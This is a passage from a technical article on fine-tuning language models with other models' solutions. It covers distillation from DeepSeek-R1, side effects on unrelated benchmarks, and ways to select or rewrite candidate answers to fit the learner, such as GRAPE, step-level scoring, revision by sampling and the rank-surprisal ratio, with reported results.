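Fine-tuning scored much higher on AIME and code. The gap on MATH-500 was small because both models were already close to the maximum score.

However, this is not a fair test of on-policy against off-policy sampling, because R1's examples gave the learner information that it could not get from its own attempts. A verifier's verdict on an answer provides at most one bit, so 16 attempts at a problem yield at most 16 bits. A single solution from R1, a much larger model that DeepSeek had already trained, contains thousands of tokens of working, including methods that the learner might never have tried. The mismatch between sampler and learner may still have hurt performance, but by less than the extra information improved it.

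A fairer comparison would let both learners use the stronger model. Thinking Machines did this in its experiment with on-policy distillation, and training on answers written by the learner worked better.

Even a small number of R1's answers can be enough to beat reinforcement learning. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on one R1 answer to each of the 920 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023. They compared it with three public models that other teams had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the two stronger ones:

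| Model | Training prompts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 16.8% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| DAPO-32B (reinforcement learning) | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 13.8% |
| ORZ-32B (reinforcement learning) | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuned on R1's answers | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% |

This result did not depend on selection, because the researchers kept all of R1's answers, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. The learner mostly picked up R1's way of working. Its answers, like R1's, were full of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a check or a change of approach. These words were rare in the base model's answers and remained rare in DAPO-32B's. When the researchers blocked the learner from writing them, its scores fell but stayed comparable, so it had learned more than the words themselves.

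This fits the N-times limit. If a base model almost never abandons a failing approach and starts again, few of its own candidates will show that behavior, however large N is. But the new style used many more tokens. On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned model wrote about 14,000 tokens per answer, compared with 7,900 for DAPO-32B and 1,100 for the base model.

Reinforcement learning can further improve a model that has learned from another model. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists a score of 79.7% for Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which was trained from that model with reinforcement learning.

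### Losses on unrelated tests

Fine-tuning on another model's answers can also damage abilities unrelated to the training prompts. In 2026, researchers trained several models on other models' replies to Alpaca, a set of general chat requests. They tested each fine-tuned model on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: MATH-500, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and a set of mathematical Olympiad problems.

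Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some learners became much worse at MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems. The size of the loss varied greatly between pairs of models. With 200 problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of almost three points, so the small differences mean little. The largest losses were much larger than that.

Qwen models also got worse at mathematics after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both stronger, so imitating a less able model does not fully explain the losses. The losses also did not depend much on how improbable the replies were under the learner. The researchers think the learners picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they could not use well. For example, Qwen models stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual format after training on replies from a small Llama model. MMLU needs only a one-token answer,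 so a change in reasoning style would do little harm there. On MATH-500, the losses were larger on the harder problems.

The learners had not lost their mathematical ability. A small amount of training on chat replies that the learner had written before the experiment usually restored most of its performance, though the replies were unrelated to the tests. The gap on Olympiad problems also narrowed when the models had up to 64 attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems restored performance less reliably than training on the chat replies.

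Another test suggests that the harm came from using a different model rather than from off-policy answers in general. The researchers told each learner to answer like a pirate, then trained it on those answers without the instruction. The answers were off-policy because the learner would not normally write that way, but training on them lowered scores little or not at all, except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate speech.

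These experiments did not use best-of-N selection, and their prompts were unrelated to mathematics, so the training offered no improvement on the tests to offset the damage. The results show a possible side effect of training on another model's answers, but not the net effect of training on its best solutions to relevant problems.

### Why the results differ

The learner's starting point may explain much of the contrast between the gains from R1 and the losses from chat replies. Qwen2.5-32B was a base model that solved 17% of AIME 2024 problems and seldom wrote long solutions, so switching to R1's style could do little harm. Many of the learners that got worse at mathematics had already been trained extensively in their own style of reasoning, and replacing that style could undo some of the benefit of that training.

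The prompts differed as well. R1's solutions to competition problems demonstrate the new style on the kind of problem in the test, whereas chat replies demonstrate how another model formats and phrases its answers but include hardly any difficult mathematics. Since both the starting point and the prompts changed, these experiments cannot show which mattered more. Fine-tuning the same finished model separately on one sampler's answers to chat requests and to mathematics problems would isolate the effect of the prompts.

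The right amount of data seems to depend on the learner's size. Hu and colleagues needed only 920 long solutions to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, but *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites research in which small models got sharply worse after training on even a little long reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small learners did better with short solutions and smaller samplers, and large learners with long solutions and larger samplers. A small model may copy the length and hesitations of a long solution without being able to carry out its steps.

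A sampler's written reasoning can also make up for lower accuracy. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), learners gained more from models that reasoned explicitly than from larger or more accurate models that did not. Training on the weaker models' answers could produce results close to those of reinforcement learning at much lower cost.

A strong sampler's main advantage is that it solves problems other models can't, but a study's choice of prompts can hide this. Yang, Tao and colleagues used only tasks that all four models had solved. This was sensible for comparing answer quality, but it discarded every task that Claude could solve and DeepSeek couldn't. Tian, Ji and colleagues sampled each model until it produced an acceptable answer, which also removes much of the benefit of succeeding more often. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues fixed the compute and let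 the number of solved problems vary.

For best-of-N, a strong sampler is therefore most useful on prompts where cheaper models, including the learner, rarely find a correct answer. When several samplers succeed, the learner may gain more from the one whose answers it can best imitate, and choosing answers by how well they suit the learner could help.

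## Choosing or rewriting candidates to suit the learner

The learner may gain more from another model's candidates if a team first brings them closer to what the learner would write. This approach falls between training on the other model's winners unchanged and requiring fresh candidates from the learner. Importance weights and Jackpot, by contrast, change how much each sampled token counts but leave the answers as the sampler wrote them.

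### Choosing the most probable answer

The simplest approach is to look for a good answer that already has a fairly high probability under the learner. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, call their version GRAPE:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt, from existing datasets or by sampling several models.
2. Remove the wrong answers, if the task allows a check.
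3. Calculate how probable each remaining answer is under the learner, before any fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tune the learner on the most probable one.

Calculating the probability takes one pass through a finished answer, which uses much less compute than generating one. It doesn't require the sampler's probabilities, so it also works with answers from companies that return only text.

Comparing whole-answer probabilities would favor short answers, so the usual measure is the average log-probability per token. Suppose a team has four candidates for a mathematics problem and the verifier accepts three:

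| Answer | Verifier | Tokens | Average log-probability | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 120 | −0.25 | −30 |
| B | Correct | 150 | −0.40 | −60 |
| C | Correct | 40 | −0.90 | −36 |
| D | Correct | 200 | −0.70 | −140 |

Ordinary best-of-4 would pick B, C or D at random, because all three score 1. Choosing by fit picks B, whose average log-probability corresponds to a typical token probability of 67%, compared with 41% for C and 50% for D. Choosing by total log-probability would pick C because it is short. Without the verifier, choosing by either measure would pick A, the wrong answer.

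Among the candidates with the top score, the selection rule now chooses the one that fits the learner best, as measured by (1/T) log q(y), where T is the number of tokens. Reward-model scores rarely tie, so a team using a reward model would have to decide how much reward to give up for a better fit. It could, for example, treat all scores within a set margin of the best as equal.

This rule can only choose from the answers the sampler wrote. If 5% of a sampler's correct answers are in a style that suits the learner, a set of three correct answers includes at least one of them 14% of the time, and a set of 20 does 64% of the time.

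Zhang and colleagues first tested GRAPE on about 80,800 prompts in coding, mathematics and logic from a dataset called UltraInteract. They added answers from six larger models, removed the wrong ones, and let GRAPE choose as many answers per prompt as the original dataset had. These are average scores on coding and mathematics tests:

| Learner | Original dataset | Llama-3.1-405B's answers | Three times as many random answers | GRAPE |
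|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 38.8% | 31.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1% | 42.9% | 39.4% | 56.7% |

This experiment had no control with the same number of answers chosen at random, but the next one did. It used 350,400 prompts that had at least two answers in the public training data of the open models Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. GRAPE beat random choice by about 2.5 to 4 points on average across chat, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding tests. Choosing the least probable answers did 2 to 3.5 points worse than random choice. (The results table labels this group "Highest", apparently by mistake.) On MATH alone, GRAPE beat random choice by 4.0 to 4.6 points.

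GRAPE can also choose among answers from a single model, which makes it off-policy best-of-N with fit as the score. With ten answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-72B, it raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 33.1%, compared with 24.3% for training on an existing set of Qwen2.5-72B answers. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 25.8% to 28.1%, so much of the improvement may come from longer answers.

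### Scoring long reasoning step by step

Just, Ko and Jia (2025) report in *The Signal Is in the Steps* that GRAPE's rule becomes unreliable when the candidates are long solutions from several reasoning models. The rule still worked with a single sampler. A Qwen learner scored 38.2% after training on the most probable third of QwQ-32B's answers and 32.0% after training on the least probable third. But the rule ranked three samplers incorrectly. Qwen3-32B's solutions were the most probable under both 7- and 32-billion-parameter learners, yet training on them produced the least accurate models, while training on QwQ-32B's solutions produced the most accurate.

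Repetition is one reason a solution can look like a good fit for the learner. One solution states its answer, 177, three times. The learner gives the last digit a probability of 16% when the solution first calculates it, 90% when the solution checks the result, and 99.99% in the final line. Only the first figure reflects how hard the calculation is for the learner, but the other two raise the average.

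Filler has a similar effect. Suppose two solutions are equally long. In the first, 20 important tokens are each about seven times less probable than their counterparts in the second (a difference of 2 in log-probability), but every other token is 1% more probable. By a formula that Just and colleagues derive, the first solution has the higher average log-probability if the solutions are longer than 4,020 tokens.

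Their alternative, local average log probability (LALP), scores each reasoning step separately. A language model splits the solution into steps, and LALP then calculates the average log probability of each step's tokens under the learner, given only the problem and a few preceding steps. The final score is the average of the step scores, so a long step counts no more than a short one.

Just and colleagues argue that learners reuse familiar steps in new combinations instead of recalling whole solutions. In their data, steps from test solutions had an average similarity of 0.94 to the nearest training step, compared with 0.76 for whole solutions. This difference is weak evidence for their claim, because short passages are more likely than long ones to resemble each other.

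The results are stronger evidence. For each of 817 mathematics prompts, the researchers chose one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B or QwQ-32B. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests:

| Choice of solution | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.3% | 44.5% |
| Random | 40.7% | 65.1% |
| Most probable as a whole | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Lowest step-level score | 39.9% | 62.3% |
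| Highest step-level score | 44.0% | 72.6% |

For the larger learner, choosing answers by whole-answer probability did worse than choosing at random, while choosing by the step-level score did 7.5 points better than random. But training on QwQ-32B's solutions alone gave 71.9%, so picking the best sampler was enough to get most of that gain. For the smaller learner, about half of the step-level score's gain over whole-answer probability came from solving three more problems on a 30-problem test.

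Choosing solutions by LALP instead of whole-answer probability also gave better results outside mathematics, by 9.1 points on graduate-level science questions and 2.9 on hard LiveCodeBench problems, although the training solutions were all mathematical. LALP requires a separate scoring pass for each step, and a long solution has roughly 100 to 300 steps. It also can't detect an early error if later steps follow from it consistently.

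Other evidence on local scoring is mixed. Yang and colleagues compared 11 reasoning models as samplers and measured how well different scores predicted the results for five learners. The average rank correlation was 0.49 for whole-answer probability and 0.51 for a local version. But their local version gave every token equal weight, so it lacked LALP's protection against long-winded steps.

In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) score only the part of a solution where the learner went wrong. The learner attempts each problem five times. If any attempt fails, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes five corrected solutions, using a prompt suited to the learner's pattern of mistakes. A verifier removes the wrong ones, and the method keeps the solution whose first eight sentences after the learner's error are the most probable.

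This directly tests choosing the best score subject to fit, because the random control chose from the same correct candidates. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.0% on five mathematics tests with the local score, 77.3% with the probability of the whole correction, and 76.6% with random choice. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the local score beat random choice by 1.0 point. The prompts mattered more than the selection, since using one generic prompt for every mistake lowered the Llama model's average to 72.9%. On MATH, both learners did better with a rival method for training on corrected mistakes.

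### Revising expert solutions

If none of the candidates suits the learner, rewriting can produce one that does. *Mind the Gap* (2025) keeps one of the learner's own correct answers if there is one. Otherwise the learner rewrites the expert solution in its own words, and if the rewritten version fails the check, the expert solution goes into the training set unchanged. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) keeps the check and the fallback but trains a model to do the rewriting.

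Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, revise each expert solution many times. They aim for the distribution

p_C(x) = p(x)/Z if x is in C, and 0 otherwise

where p(x) is the probability of answer x under the learner's starting model. C is the set of answers equivalent to the expert's, which in mathematics means those that use its information and reach the correct result. Z is the total probability of those answers. Of all the distributions that produce only answers in C, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

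On-policy best-of-N with a verifier has essentially the same target, because it leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged. The expert solution helps where the model would almost never find a correct answer by itself. The sampling loop works as follows:

1. Show the starting model the problem and the expert solution, and have it write the first 32 tokens of its own version.
2. Pick a random point in the text so far and have the model rewrite everything after it, with the expert solution still in view.
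3. Calculate the probability of the old and new versions without the expert solution in view, and keep the more probable one.
4. After ten such revisions, write the next 32 tokens and return to step 2.

The underlying algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings, would replace version x with x′ with probability

min(1, [p(x′)/p(x)] × [κ(x′→x)/κ(x→x′)])

where κ(x→x′) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. If the new version is half as probable and proposals are equally likely in both directions, the rule accepts it half the time. With enough revisions, this would produce samples from the target distribution. Karan and colleagues never accept a less probable version, which saves computation. Their procedure is therefore closer to a search for the most typical correct answers than to a fair sample of them.

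Revising a T-token solution takes about S × T²/(4B) generated tokens, where S is the number of revisions per block and B is the block length. With S = 10 and B = 32, a 400-token solution takes about 12,500 tokens, or 31 times its length. The same number of tokens would be enough to draw 31 candidates from the learner. On a problem that the learner solves 10% of the time, at least one candidate would be correct 96% of the time, so revision is worthwhile mainly on harder problems. A 14,000-token reasoning trace would take about 15 million tokens to revise unless the blocks were longer.

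The table compares fine-tuning on different versions of the expert solutions with on-policy training. For chemistry and medicine, the on-policy method is self-distillation, in which the teacher and student are copies of the same model but only the teacher is given the expert solution. For mathematics, it is a form of GRPO that uses the expert solutions as hints.

| Learner and held-out test | Before training | Original solutions | One rewrite | Revised solutions | On-policy method |
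|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chemistry | 34.3% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, chemistry | 32.8% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harder MATH problems | 31.5% | 24.3% | – | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, medicine | 35.3% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |

Revision helped most in mathematics, where training on the original solutions made the model worse. Running GRPO afterwards raised the score to 54.5%. In medicine, training on revised answers scored only a point higher than training on the originals, but it did much less damage to other skills. The average on five unrelated tests fell from 59.7% to 35.3% after training on the original answers, but only to 51.6% after training on the revised ones. A single rewrite gave 51.2%, so repeated revisions added little to this average.

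Karan and colleagues also report a much larger lead on MATH-500, 58.2% against 31.3% for GRPO, but that gap is hard to trust. GRPO scored 45.7% on the harder MATH problems, so its lower score on a test that includes easier ones may reflect answer formatting. The 8,230 training problems also outnumber the 7,500 in MATH's official training set, so some must come from the test set, which is the source of MATH-500.

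Another experiment shows that the revision has to suit the learner. The Qwen model scored 57.3% after training on chemistry solutions revised for Olmo, compared with 61.8% after training on the unrevised solutions. About 94% of the solutions in each revised set were correct, so errors don't explain the difference. None of the experiments tested coding.

### Finishing another model's solution

Another option, used in *Reuse your FLOPs*, is to give the learner the opening of a stored solution and have it write the rest. Suppose the learner solves a problem 0.1% of the time from the beginning, but 25% of the time from an opening that contains the key idea. The chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct is then 0.8% without the opening and 90% with it.

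The researchers tested this on 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost never solved. They cut the stored solution to each problem at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The learner trained on the 3,000 resulting openings and on the original problems. The updates excluded the tokens in the openings, so the learner was never trained to imitate text it was very unlikely to write.

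The strongest alternative was to fine-tune on the stored solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. Training from openings reached the same reward with half the compute, even including the compute used to find the stored solutions. By the end, the Llama model's accuracy on the training problems without openings was more than 45 points higher than with the alternative. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025.

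Openings from Qwen3-4B worked about as well for the Llama learner as its own openings, although they were further off-policy. The training used REINFORCE, which also learns from wrong continuations, so a best-of-N version might gain less.

### Familiar answers and new ones

Training on the most familiar answers may improve the learner least. Suppose the learner usually tries algebra, and an outside sampler provides one correct solution by algebra and another by geometry. Choosing the solution that best fits the learner keeps the algebra and discards the geometry, which is what made the outside sampler useful. The loss is smaller on problems that the learner never solves, because any correct solution is new.

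An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this objection. They fine-tuned a base model, then trained a new copy of the base model on the fine-tuned model's answers. For three learners, average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a lack of variety, though the fine-tuned models may also have made more mistakes than the original samplers.

Yang and colleagues likewise found that moderately familiar solutions worked best. They measured familiarity by average surprisal, where a token's surprisal is −log of its probability. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.6% after training on solutions from Magistral-Small (average surprisal 0.55), 52.0% with those from Qwen3-8B (0.65), and 42.7% with those from GPT-OSS-20B (1.36).

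They therefore propose the rank-surprisal ratio, which divides the sum of the token ranks by the sum of the surprisals. The learner's most probable next token has rank 1, its second choice has rank 2, and so on up to a cap of 100. Lower ratios are better:

| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already expected | 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Unusual but plausible | 5% | 2 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
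| Foreign to the learner | 0.1% | 60 | 6.9 | 8.7 |

These invented tokens show how the ratio penalises both text the learner would have written anyway and text far from anything it would write. In the experiment, the ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with the learners' results. Lowering the cap to 50 reduced the correlation to 0.70.

The researchers then used the ratio to choose one of 33 solutions to each of 5,000 problems:

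| Learner | Random | Most probable | Lowest rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2% | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 23.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 46.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9% | 28.9% | 34.8% |

Choosing solutions by the ratio gained 6 to 8 points over choosing at random, while choosing the most probable solution gained at most about 3. The researchers did not remove wrong answers first, and about 19% of the solutions chosen for Qwen2.5-7B were wrong, so adding a verifier might help further. They tested mainly mathematics and did not test code.

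Rewriting may avoid part of the trade-off, because it can keep an unfamiliar idea while making the wording familiar. After training on revised chemistry solutions, the Olmo model solved more problems than the starting model, even when both had many attempts. It reached success rates of up to 67% on some problems that the starting model never solved.

Learners that start from another solution's opening can also learn to use a different approach from the one it follows. On one problem in *Reuse your FLOPs*, the learner at first followed the openings and used the Erdős–Gallai theorem in about 90% of its continuations. During training, it increasingly used an approach based on Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its early continuations. It made the same change when it attempted the problem without an opening.

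It is less clear whether revision would preserve an unfamiliar way of reasoning, such as the self-checking that Qwen2.5-32B learned from R1. A method that favors probable text might remove self-checking because the base model seldom writes it. Karan and colleagues limited their solutions to 1,856 tokens, far shorter than most of R1's, so their experiments don't show whether this happens. One could test this directly by revising R1's long solutions to make them more probable under a base model, then checking whether the learner still learns to correct itself.
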